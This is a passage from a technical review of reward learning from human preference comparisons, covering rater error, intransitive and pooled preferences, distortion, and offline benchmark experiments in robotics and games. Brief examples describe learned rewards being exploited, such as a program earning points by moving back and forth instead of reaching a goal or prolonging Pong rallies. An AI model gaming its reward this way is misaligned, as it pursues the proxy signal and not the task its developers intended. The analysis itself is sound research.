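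Trimming can't restore the true labels, and it makes the fit worse when the data are clean. At a reward gap of 3, the worse action wins about 47 comparisons in 1,000. Discarding the least probable 5% of comparisons removes all of those wins, which are the only evidence of the size of the gap, so the fitted gap rises to the cap.

Scalar rewards offer no clear protection against corrupted data. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the method to several interacting agents and note that earlier work on scalar rewards found the same pattern, with errors proportional to ε under full coverage and to √ε under weaker coverage. With scalar rewards, however, it is enough for the data to cover the states and actions at each step, while with comparisons the differences between paired trajectories must also cover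 the features that determine reward.

### Careless raters and misinformed raters

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater's competence with two numbers. The first, β, measures how deliberately the rater chooses. A rater with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β always picks the trajectory they believe is better. The second, λ, measures how well the rater knows the true reward. The rater's weight on each feature equals the true weight plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1/λ.

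More comparisons can overcome the noise that a low β adds to the labels, but when a low λ gives a rater a mistaken idea of the task, more comparisons from that rater only confirm the mistake. For example, one answer might be one unit more accurate than another but one unit less polite. If the true weights on accuracy and politeness are 1 and 0.5, the first answer is better by 0.5. With a λ of 2, about 24% of raters would think the second was better. Averaging the weights of 25 raters with independent errors would reduce the chance of getting the order wrong to about 0.02%. Spreading a fixed number of comparisons over many raters therefore helps, unless they all share the same misconception.

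Agnihotri and colleagues' algorithm uses β and λ to set how much weight an existing dataset gets, then collects new comparisons. In each round, it draws two plausible models of the task and computes the best policy for each, and the rater compares a trajectory from each policy. On two small control tasks, the final policy was closer to optimal when β or λ was higher. A larger initial dataset also helped, even when the rater was mediocre. Agnihotri and colleagues also prove a bound on the rater's error rate, but one of its terms appears to have the wrong sign, because it implies that less knowledgeable raters err less often.

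Scalar ratings would reduce the effect of carelessness only if raters were less noisy when scoring than when choosing. They would not help when raters misunderstand the task, because the misunderstanding affects both scores and choices.

### Raters who judge decisions

Reward models usually assume that a rater adds up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people pay more attention to whether the program is acting well. They measure this by regret, the amount of expected return that a clip's actions give up compared with optimal behaviour. When the environment is deterministic,

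regret = V\*(start) − [ sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end) ]

where V\* is the value of a state under the optimal policy.

For example, a program might lose 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a rater who adds up rewards has no preference. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the Bradley–Terry formula uses negative regret in place of reward, the rater picks the first clip 98% of the time.

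Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet touched the wall. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the penalty for the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

They also collected people's preferences in a deterministic, grid-based driving game. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model, and the rewards it learned led to better policies. They also proved that unlimited regret-based preferences over all pairs of clips identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Preferences based on summed reward can fail to do so when the rater makes no mistakes, when trajectories can have different lengths, or when each clip contains only one step.

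A learner that assumes the wrong one of these two models can still learn a good policy. A clip's regret is minus the sum of its actions' advantages under the optimal policy. So if raters judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward, the learner will tend to recover those advantages as its rewards. Jia and colleagues proved that training on advantages leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

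The unknown constant can still make moving back and forth more rewarding than reaching the goal. In the example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. If the fit added 2 to both, the program could earn 2 points every two steps by moving back and forth forever, but only 10 points in total by going straight to the goal.

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise optimal behaviour, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks. When raters compare two single actions in the same state, the model is equivalent to Zhan and colleagues' assumption that choices depend on differences in Q\*. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question.

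Numerical ratings from people have the same ambiguity. They are safe to use as a reward when people score how well the program is acting, which is something like an advantage, but not when people score how promising the situation looks, which is something like a value.

### Preferences that go in circles

No reward function can represent a rater who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky that found such intransitive preferences in people.

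Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The answer with the highest fitted reward then depends on which pairs the dataset contains:

| Pairs that raters compare equally often | Highest fitted reward | Answer that usually beats it |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C and A–C | A | C, 60% of the time |
| A–B and B–C | A | C, 60% of the time |
| A–B and A–C | C | B, 60% of the time |
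| B–C and A–C | B | A, 90% of the time |

If raters followed the Bradley–Terry model, all four datasets would eventually lead to the same answer, because any two of the gaps determine the third. The method can fill in missing comparisons only if the raters are consistent in this sense.

An alternative goal is the von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It always exists, but it may have to choose at random. In this example, it chooses A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call it a maximal lottery.

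Wang and colleagues find this policy by having two learners compete in separate copies of the same task. If only the final state matters, as when a rater judges whether a kitchen is clean, the rater compares the two final states, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Each learner runs an existing algorithm for rewards that can change between episodes. For tasks with *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps, the method needs at most on the order of S²AH³/ε² comparisons. The bound has no exponential factor because the method does not convert win rates into reward gaps.

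One drawback of the von Neumann winner is that it depends only on how often a policy wins, not on how much better it is. If one policy always earns 1 and another earns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, a rater who never errs prefers the first 60% of the time, although the second earns 4 on average. Wang and colleagues note that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy if a reward function explains the preferences and transitions are deterministic.

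Missing comparisons also matter more when the learner doesn't assume a model such as Bradley–Terry. Under that model, 19 pairs can connect 20 actions and identify every reward gap. Otherwise, the learner needs evidence on all 190 pairs.

Raters' preferences can form a cycle, in which they usually prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. A single average score for each answer can't represent that cycle, and the policy would still choose an answer that raters would usually reject in favour of another.

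### Agreement rates

When two raters disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Agreement rates alone don't show which is true. Any two of the research-report experts mentioned earlier agreed 71.4% of the time. The share of unanimous verdicts among Zhao and colleagues' painting specialists implies that any two of them agreed about 73% of the time, assuming every comparison was equally difficult and they chose independently.

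An agreement rate of 71.4% could mean that every expert picks the better report 83% of the time. It could also mean that 83% of experts always hold one view and 17% always hold the opposite view. Asking the same experts again would help distinguish the two cases, because they would repeat their own choices about 71% of the time in the first case and always in the second. A dataset with only one comparison per pair contains no such evidence. The distinction matters because more labels reduce noise but don't resolve a real disagreement.

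### Fitting one reward model to several groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. A chatbot trained on comparisons from all the users therefore learns to leave it out.

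Suppose 20% of users value the information at +10 and the other 80% value it at −1, so its average value is +1.2. If every user follows the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that includes the information wins only 42% of comparisons. The fitted reward gap is −0.34, so the policy learns to omit the information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by their average win rate against the other answers, which is equivalent to the Borda count, a traditional voting rule. This ranking gives too little weight to strong preferences, as in the grant example. It can be wrong even when, in every pair, a majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average utility in every case, however many comparisons it has. Pooling is usually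 harmless if users' disagreements follow the same distribution for every answer.

Fitting numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average utility. In the grant example, it would give +1.2 and include the information. This works only if users report their utilities honestly and on the same scale. If the scale ran from −10 to 10 and everyone exaggerated to get their way, the average would be −6. Comparisons also give people an incentive to misreport, because strategic voting can change a Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to extreme preferences can also be dangerous.

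Mixing comparisons made under different instructions has a similar effect to mixing comparisons from different groups of people. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer.

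| Training comparisons | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, with a distribution of scores, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the proposed method, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The cautious version uses a score near the bottom of each answer's range, so it penalises answers that are helpful but harmful. This resembles pessimism, but the range represents disagreement among the labels, so it does not necessarily narrow as the dataset grows, nor is it necessarily wide for answers that nobody has compared.

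### When the choice of pairs decides the result

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss from pooling as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy. Each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, and β now measures how strongly differences in utility affect their choices. When β is 5, a rater picks their least preferred answer over their favourite less than 1% of the time.

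Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 2.5% of raters give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the rest give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. With a β of 5, every answer wins half its comparisons, because the few raters who love the special answer choose it almost every time, while the rest reject it only slightly more than half the time. The special answer has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can identify it from the comparisons, although average ratings would.

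Fitting a single reward model can do much worse than this if the comparisons are unbalanced. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three answers. The table gives a version with β = 5, in which raters compare P and Q only with R.

| Answer | Utility to 97% of raters | Utility to 3% of raters | Average utility | Wins against R | Fitted reward relative to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% | −3.40 |
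| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% | −3.28 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – | 0 |

P is more than six times as valuable as Q on average, and it would win 71% of direct comparisons between them. But the model gives Q the higher reward because Q wins slightly more comparisons against R than P does. Those extra wins come from the few raters who love Q. Every rater is consistent, and an unlimited number of comparisons with R would produce the same ranking.

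The error does no harm if the policy can choose R. But suppose the starting model gives P and Q half the time each and almost never gives R, and a penalty keeps the policy close to that model. The policy then has to choose between P and Q, and it picks Q.

P would come out ahead even if raters compared it with Q only about once for every 110 times they compared each of them with R. The example therefore works only if R is very common in the comparisons and very rare in the starting model's answers. This could happen if, for example, raters compared every answer with one written by an expert. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the starting model itself.

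They prove that, in general, the distortion of a single fitted reward model can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay close to its starting point. If the dataset can over-represent particular pairs, not just particular answers, the distortion is unbounded. It is at most on the order of β² if the policy doesn't have to stay close and the two answers in each pair are drawn independently.

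Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a von Neumann winner among policies close to the starting model, has a distortion of at most

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 2.5 at a β of 5, and no method can guarantee less when there are many answers and each rater makes one comparison. The guarantee holds even if the dataset samples the pairs very unevenly, as long as every pair appears often enough to estimate its win rate. In the example, P would come out ahead of Q about 99% of the time with 30 direct comparisons, but without any, the method would have no data on the one pair that matters.

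The same issue affects public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous models, and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that its ranking could therefore depend on which models it pairs.

With scalar ratings, the number of times raters see R would affect how precisely the learner could estimate the expected scores of P and Q, but not the expected scores themselves. The mix of raters could still change the scores. If only the 3% who love Q rated it, its average score would be 1 instead of 0.03.

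## Experiments in games and robot control

Researchers can compare learning from preferences with learning from the true reward on tasks where they know that reward. They train one learner on comparisons, with the reward hidden, and another directly on the reward, then score both policies by the true reward.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues learned reward models from pairwise preferences in eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a short description of the task and were asked to pick the clip in which better things happened, judging only what they saw. They were therefore asked to compare total reward rather than regret. A simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher true reward provided a second set of comparisons.

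The researchers first removed some clues about the goal from the environments. An episode normally ends when the robot falls over or the player loses a life, and this ending is a clue even for a learner that receives no reward. The researchers replaced these endings with penalties that the learner had to discover, and covered the score on the game screens.

On the robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 simulated comparisons were nearly as good as those trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons, they slightly outperformed policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the policy gets useful feedback sooner. Human comparisons typically ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. They worked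 clearly better than simulated ones on one task, with a four-legged robot, apparently because the raters had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less helpful.

The games were harder, even with up to 5,500 comparisons:

- In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 simulated comparisons matched the true reward or came close.
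- In *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, simulated comparisons came close eventually, but learning was slower. With human comparisons, the program never got past the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
- In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, simulated comparisons never matched the true reward, though the program improved a lot.
- In *Enduro*, a racing game, a program rarely passes another car by chance, so it learns little from the true reward. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and their comparisons led to a better policy than the true reward did.

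In many of the games, agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons performed about as well as agents trained with 3,300 simulated ones. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Early labels and numerical labels

Christiano and colleagues also tested variations of their method using simulated labels. One variation, which collected all its comparisons at the start of training, performed poorly. In *Pong* it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. This was a severe test, because the policy kept exploring after the labels stopped. An offline learner also has fixed labels, but pessimism keeps its policy close to the data.

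In another variation, the simulated rater gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model fitted these totals by least squares. On the robotics tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, although an exact total contains more information than a choice. Christiano and colleagues think this happened because the rewards varied widely in size. If one clip has a total of 1,000 and two others have totals of 10 and 12, overestimating the first total by 1% adds 100 to the squared error, while swapping the other two adds only 8. In the games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

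Kharyal and colleagues used simulated raters to test the coarser rating classes described earlier. Their method, R4, learned online in six simulated control tasks. In four, it reached a significantly higher final return than every other method, including PEBBLE and SURF, a comparison-based method that uses data augmentation. All the methods had the same number of labels, so the raters who compared clips saw twice as many clips as those who rated them. R4 also used its own schedule for collecting labels, although in two of three tasks it did about as well without its special collection methods.

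Eight people then rated clips for two tasks, and their ratings worked almost as well as simulated ones. That study did not include pairwise comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed in this field between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than their authors.

### Crowdsourced comparisons on offline benchmarks

Many later experiments are offline and use D4RL, a public collection of logged datasets, mostly for simulated robots. A "medium" dataset comes from one partly trained policy. A "medium-replay" dataset contains all the experience collected while training a policy to that level, and a "medium-expert" dataset mixes data from a partly trained policy with data from an expert.

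For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no background in robotics to compare clips from such datasets. They trained the same offline algorithms on the true reward, a reward model fitted to these people's comparisons, and a reward model fitted to simulated comparisons.

The crowd's labels had unusually little noise. Workers saw five examples with an expert's analysis, and the researchers discarded labels that disagreed too often with expert answers. On one driving task, these steps raised agreement with experts to 98%. The painting specialists and research-report experts agreed with one another far less often.

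D4RL scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. When implicit Q-learning (IQL) used the crowd's comparisons instead of the true reward, its average score fell by 8 points on nine locomotion datasets, 1 point on six navigation datasets and 10 points on nine robotic-hand datasets.

With conservative Q-learning (CQL), the same switch lowered the locomotion average by 28 points and raised the robotic-hand average by 38. The increase is weak evidence for comparisons, because CQL had failed with the true reward. On expert data for handling a pen, CQL scored −1 with the true reward, while IQL scored 128. CQL's settings may have suited the scale of the reward model's output better. Because the results differed between algorithms, testing only one could have been misleading.

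The design of the reward model also mattered. On medium-replay data for a hopping robot, IQL scored 87 when the reward model was a simple network and 23 when it was a transformer, with both fitted to the same comparisons from the crowd. Yuan and colleagues tested a third algorithm, TD3BC, but its true-reward scores on all three datasets for a walking robot are identical to IQL's, which looks like a copying error.

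They also collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games. Human comparisons led to higher scores than simulated ones in all five, but in *Boxing*, *Enduro* and *Pong* the difference was within the variation between runs. In *Qbert*, training on human comparisons scored as well as training on the true reward, whereas in 2017 a program trained on more human comparisons had not got past the first level. The offline program learned from a log that may already have contained competent play, so it may not have had to discover the later levels itself.

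In three driving tasks, policies trained on the crowd's comparisons succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for policies trained on a carefully designed reward with eight components. For left turns, the rates were 70% and 53%. The "true" reward was the researchers' approximation of good driving, so a policy could succeed more often without scoring higher on it.

### Tasks that a constant reward can solve

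A high score after learning from comparisons is evidence for the reward model only if a useless reward would have led to a low score. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked whether this was so by replacing every reward in a dataset with zero or with the dataset's average. They then trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those that seem better than average.

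| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Running robot, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| Running robot, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

Only 5 of the 17 datasets met the researchers' threshold for a substantial loss. When all rewards are zero, no action looks better than any other, so AWR weights all logged actions equally and imitates the log. Imitation works well if the log shows a robot running, but it doesn't help in the mazes, where the log shows a ball travelling to one random destination after another.

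The expert data for the running robot are a poor example of this effect because AWR evidently learned little from them with any reward. With the true reward, it scored 468 on the expert data but 4,096 on the medium data.

The mazes do test what a learner gets from comparisons. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward leads to a score of 100, the better of the two constant rewards leads to about 13 in the small maze and −11 in the medium one. Shin and colleagues reached 93.5 in the small maze and 86.4 in the medium one with only 10 to 15 simulated comparisons, using pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed. Random pairs gave 78.2 and 71.6. Six people also taught the program the goal of the medium maze, and the best reported result was about 87.

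So few comparisons were enough partly because the reward depended only on the distance to one goal, and partly because the log covered the maze well. The comparisons had to identify the goal, but the program could learn how to get there from a million logged transitions that had no reward labels.

Shin and colleagues used the same separation to teach behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. They used comparisons and 1,000 random recordings of a pole on a cart to train a policy that kept the pole balanced and in view for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the data. In an open maze, the program learned from a person's comparisons to circle anticlockwise, although no recording contained a complete circuit.

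### The survival instinct

Imitation explains why training on a constant reward can work, but training can also work when the reward penalises the right behaviour. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. They used the true reward and three wrong ones: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the true reward multiplied by −1. On some datasets, policies trained on wrong rewards did better than imitation and occasionally better than policies trained on the true reward.

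Their explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. Recordings of a hopping robot stop when it falls, so they contain nothing about what happens afterwards, and a pessimistic learner avoids falling.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the wrong reward is −1 for every step, and the learner assigns a value of −200 to anything outside the log. Hopping forever has a value of −100. Falling after 50 steps has a value of about −160, with about −39 from those steps and −121 from the unknown state that follows. The robot therefore keeps hopping, although every hop gets a negative reward. This happens only if the learner is pessimistic enough. If it valued the unknown at only −50, falling would have a value of about −70, which is better than hopping.

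Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the reward it is given, even if that reward is wrong, while staying within the data. The resulting policy is good if the reward is correct or if the data are "positively biased", meaning that every policy that solves this restricted problem well also earns a high true reward. Data from an optimal policy have this property for any reward, because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally. Data from bad policies can also have it if the worst attempts end early.

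This suggests which D4RL datasets can reveal a bad reward model:

- The medium data for the hopping and walking robots are weak tests, because longer recordings nearly always have higher returns. The two most clearly pessimistic algorithms generally did well on them with wrong rewards.
- The medium-replay data for the same robots are better tests. They come from many policies, so there are many ways to stay within them, and wrong rewards generally led to worse results than the true reward.
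- The running robot's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so survival provides no guidance. On its medium-expert data, performance fell as the reward became more wrong.
- Expert data are weak tests for most algorithms.

The algorithm also affects whether an experiment can detect a bad reward model. On the hopping robot's medium-replay data, AWR did no better with the true reward than with a constant, so an AWR experiment on that dataset could not detect one. On the walking robot's data, CQL almost always failed with wrong rewards, except on the expert dataset. Its score of 76 on the medium data with crowdsourced comparisons, against 81 with the true reward, is therefore better evidence that the labels were informative than one would conclude from the dataset alone.

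Averaged over all of D4RL, results from training on comparisons look closer to results from training on the true reward than they are on the harder tests. On the medium-replay data for the hopping and walking robots, IQL trained on the crowd's comparisons scored 10 and 15 points lower than with the true reward when the reward model was the simple one, and 75 and 26 points lower when it was the transformer. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control whenever researchers evaluate an offline algorithm.

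This objection applies less to the results of Christiano and colleagues. They removed early episode endings, and their policies learned online, so there was no logged data to stay close to.

### Robot-arm data that require a reward

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) collected new data to avoid the survival instinct. They took the data from the training history of policies for eight robot-arm tasks, such as closing a box or pulling a lever. A simulated rater compared 25-step clips and called a tie when their total rewards were close. IQL then trained a policy on the fitted rewards, except for the two methods that need no reward model. With the true reward, IQL succeeded in 86% of attempts on average.

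| Method | Success with 500 comparisons | Success with 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, random pairs | 40% | 44% |
| Transformer reward model | 41% | 39% |
| Pairs on which an ensemble disagreed | 43% | 43% |
| Partial rankings (SeqRank) | 50% | 54% |
| Ranked lists (LiRE) | 75% | 83% |
| Inverse preference learning, no reward model | 24% | 30% |
| Direct preference-based policy optimisation, no reward model | 15% | 16% |

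For most methods, doubling the number of comparisons made little difference. One likely reason is the shape of the comparison graph. If each of 500 comparisons involves two new clips, the graph consists of 500 separate pairs, connected only by the network's shared features.

Choi and colleagues' method, LiRE, inserts each new clip into a ranked list by binary search. The rater first compares the new clip with the middle clip in the list, then with the middle clip of the half where it belongs, and so on. Placing a clip among 15 others takes at most four comparisons. The method then trains the reward model on every pair in the list. With 500 comparisons it used about 240 clips, but each comparison yielded about 11 training pairs.

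LiRE also models the probability that clip A beats clip B as r(A)/(r(A) + r(B)), with positive rewards, instead of using the Bradley–Terry formula with exponentials. The new clip rewards are in effect the exponentials of the old ones. Three clips that would have had rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would get 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which puts the best clip further above the others. Because the simulated rater never errs, its choices show only the order of the clips, and the fitting method determines much of the spacing between their rewards.

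Ranked lists and the new formula worked best together. In the box-closing task, the success rate was 10% with neither, 23% with ranked lists alone, 11% with the new formula alone and 52% with both. For lever pulling, the rates in the same order were 51%, 58%, 70% and 96%.

A mistake during binary search could put a clip in the wrong part of the list, but LiRE was fairly robust to errors. On lever pulling, it performed better with 30% of the labels flipped than a model that used the new formula and random pairs with clean labels.

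In one button-pressing task, policies trained with LiRE on 1,000 comparisons succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 56% for policies trained on the true reward. As in the driving tasks, success and total reward are different measures. On harder locomotion tasks, training on the true reward worked much better. With 500 comparisons, LiRE's return for a walking humanoid was 104, compared with 251 for the true reward. For a simpler walking robot, LiRE's return was 822, compared with 840 for the true reward.

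### Methods without a reward model

The two weakest methods in the table learn from comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Inverse preference learning, by Hejna and Sadigh, fits a Q-function to the comparisons. It recovers each step's reward as the Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state, so it still depends on value learning.

Direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO) uses neither rewards nor values. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, measure the average distance between the policy's actions and those in a clip, and train the policy to be closer to the preferred clip. If the distances are *d₁* for the preferred clip and *d₂* for the other, training raises

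exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−λd₂))

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the policy could drift away from both clips equally without any penalty. With λ = 0.5 and distances of 0.2 and 0.6, the expression equals 0.52, and it falls to 0.40 if both distances grow by 1.

DPPO also gets more training data from a small set of labels. It first trains a network to predict preferences, then uses the predictions to label as many pairs from the log as needed. An extra term in the loss penalizes strong predicted preferences between two clips that overlap almost completely.

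On D4RL tasks with 100 to 500 human comparisons, An and colleagues found that DPPO matched or beat methods that fit a reward model. On some tasks with many joints to control, it also beat offline learning from the true reward. DPPO's 15% success rate on the robot-arm data is hard to reconcile with those results. One possible explanation is that DPPO works much like imitation, which is a strong strategy on many D4RL datasets. It has no value function, so it cannot learn that an ordinary-looking action in one clip leads to a success recorded in another.

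Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, also trains the policy directly but assumes that raters judge by regret. In the version of reinforcement learning it uses, the logarithm of the optimal policy's probability for an action is proportional to the action's advantage. The method can therefore replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's log-probabilities, summed over each clip. If raters judge by regret, the fitted policy already accounts for long-run consequences, so TD learning is unnecessary.

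### Matched scores

Within each row below, the learning algorithm is the same for every source of reward. Maze scores are scaled so that the true reward gives 100. Scores for the locomotion, navigation and robotic-hand datasets are D4RL scores, and percentages are success rates.

| Task and labels | Source | Algorithm | True reward | Simulated comparisons | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
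| Small maze, 10–15 simulated comparisons | Shin and colleagues | AWR | 100 | 93.5 | – |
| Medium maze, 10–15 simulated comparisons | Shin and colleagues | AWR | 100 | 86.4 | about 87 |
| Hopping robot, medium-replay | Yuan and colleagues | IQL | 97.4 | 70.1 | 87.1 |
| Hopping robot, medium-replay | Yuan and colleagues | CQL | 95.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Walking robot, medium-replay | Yuan and colleagues | IQL | 82.2 | 68.6 | 67.3 |
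| Running robot, medium-expert | Yuan and colleagues | IQL | 94.7 | 92.2 | 91.0 |
| Nine locomotion datasets | Yuan and colleagues | IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Six navigation datasets | Yuan and colleagues | IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Nine robotic-hand datasets | Yuan and colleagues | IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| *Breakout*, 2,000 comparisons | Yuan and colleagues | CQL | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| *Qbert*, 2,000 comparisons | Yuan and colleagues | CQL | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
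| Three driving tasks | Yuan and colleagues | IQL | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| Eight robot-arm tasks, 1,000 random pairs | Choi and colleagues | IQL | 86% | 44% | – |
| Eight robot-arm tasks, 1,000 comparisons in ranked lists | Choi and colleagues | IQL | 86% | 83% | – |

The D4RL scores for learning from comparisons are for the simple reward model. There is extra reason for caution about the navigation row, because An and colleagues avoided these tasks after finding a serious bug in the environment.

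Human comparisons did about as well as simulated ones in many rows, so rater error explains little of the gap to the true reward. The two robot-arm rows use the same number of labels from the same perfect rater, but their success rates differ by 39 percentage points.

### Conservative planning under poor coverage

None of the reward-model methods in the table is pessimistic about the reward itself. IQL keeps the policy near the logged actions, but it treats the fitted reward as correct. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to the reward model and to a learned model of the environment. Their method, MCP, looks for the policy π that solves

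max over π, min over (r, P) of [ J(π; r, P) − E_ref[r] + λ₁ · E₁(r) + λ₂ · E₂(P) ]

Here *P* is a model of the environment, and E_ref[r] is the reference's average reward, as in FREEHAND. E₁ measures how much the reward gaps under *r* differ from those of the maximum-likelihood fit on the labelled pairs, and E₂ measures the same difference for the predicted transitions. This is close to the approximation that Zhan and colleagues suggested, and the new paper proves a guarantee for it.

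Wang and Zhou say the guarantee requires the log to cover only the comparator policy, but their bound also contains a factor for how much larger the environment model's error is under the policies that training passes through than on the log. The first of these policies picks actions uniformly at random, so if random actions lead to states that the log lacks, this factor can be very large even when the log covers the comparator perfectly.

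They tested MCP on Choi and colleagues' robot-arm data. The introduction mentions real human feedback, but according to the appendix the labels came from the true reward. MCP had the best average rank among the six preference-based methods in their comparison. Its average success rate was less impressive:

| Method | Success with 500 comparisons | Success with 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 49% | 54% |
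| Kang and Oh's adversarial method | 54% | 56% |
| Ordinary reward model with IQL | 49% | 51% |

Ranks don't show how large the differences between methods are. With 500 comparisons, MCP beat the ordinary reward model by about one percentage point in both drawer opening and lever pulling, but in a sweeping task MCP succeeded 11% of the time and the ordinary model 87%. The comparison of methods also leaves out LiRE, whose reported success rate is higher on all eight tasks with both numbers of comparisons.

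With 500 comparisons on the same tasks, the ordinary reward model averages 49% here and 40% in Choi and colleagues' paper. Differences of a few points between methods from separate papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

Pessimism about the models still helped within MCP. In lever pulling, the policy made little progress when Wang and Zhou removed either penalty. On two robots with many more joints, MCP earned 65% of the true-reward policy's return for a humanoid and 74% for a four-legged robot, compared with 59% and 65% for the ordinary reward model. The true-reward policies were trained with IQL, so the gaps from their returns reflect differences in both algorithm and labels.

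## Evidence from language models

When a language model's whole response counts as one action, the horizon is 1 but the number of possible actions is enormous. Raters see only responses that existing models produced. Language models are therefore an extreme case of learning from comparisons that cover few of the possible actions.

### How few responses raters can compare

Some of the experiments below use summaries of at most 53 tokens. If only two tokens were plausible at each position, a post would have 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, plausible summaries. The densest dataset in this section compares 600 responses to each prompt, which would be about one summary in 15 trillion, and ten times as many labels would still leave almost all of the summaries untested.

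The share of responses that raters compare can't determine whether training works. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) proves this for a learner that must pick a good response from several candidates. Whether it can learn to pick well depends on the complexity of the class of reward functions, not on the number of possible responses. For example, if good responses were those below some unknown length, the learner could pick the shortest candidate, which would be good whenever any candidate was, so it would need no labels. If any pattern of good and bad responses were possible, no finite dataset would be enough.

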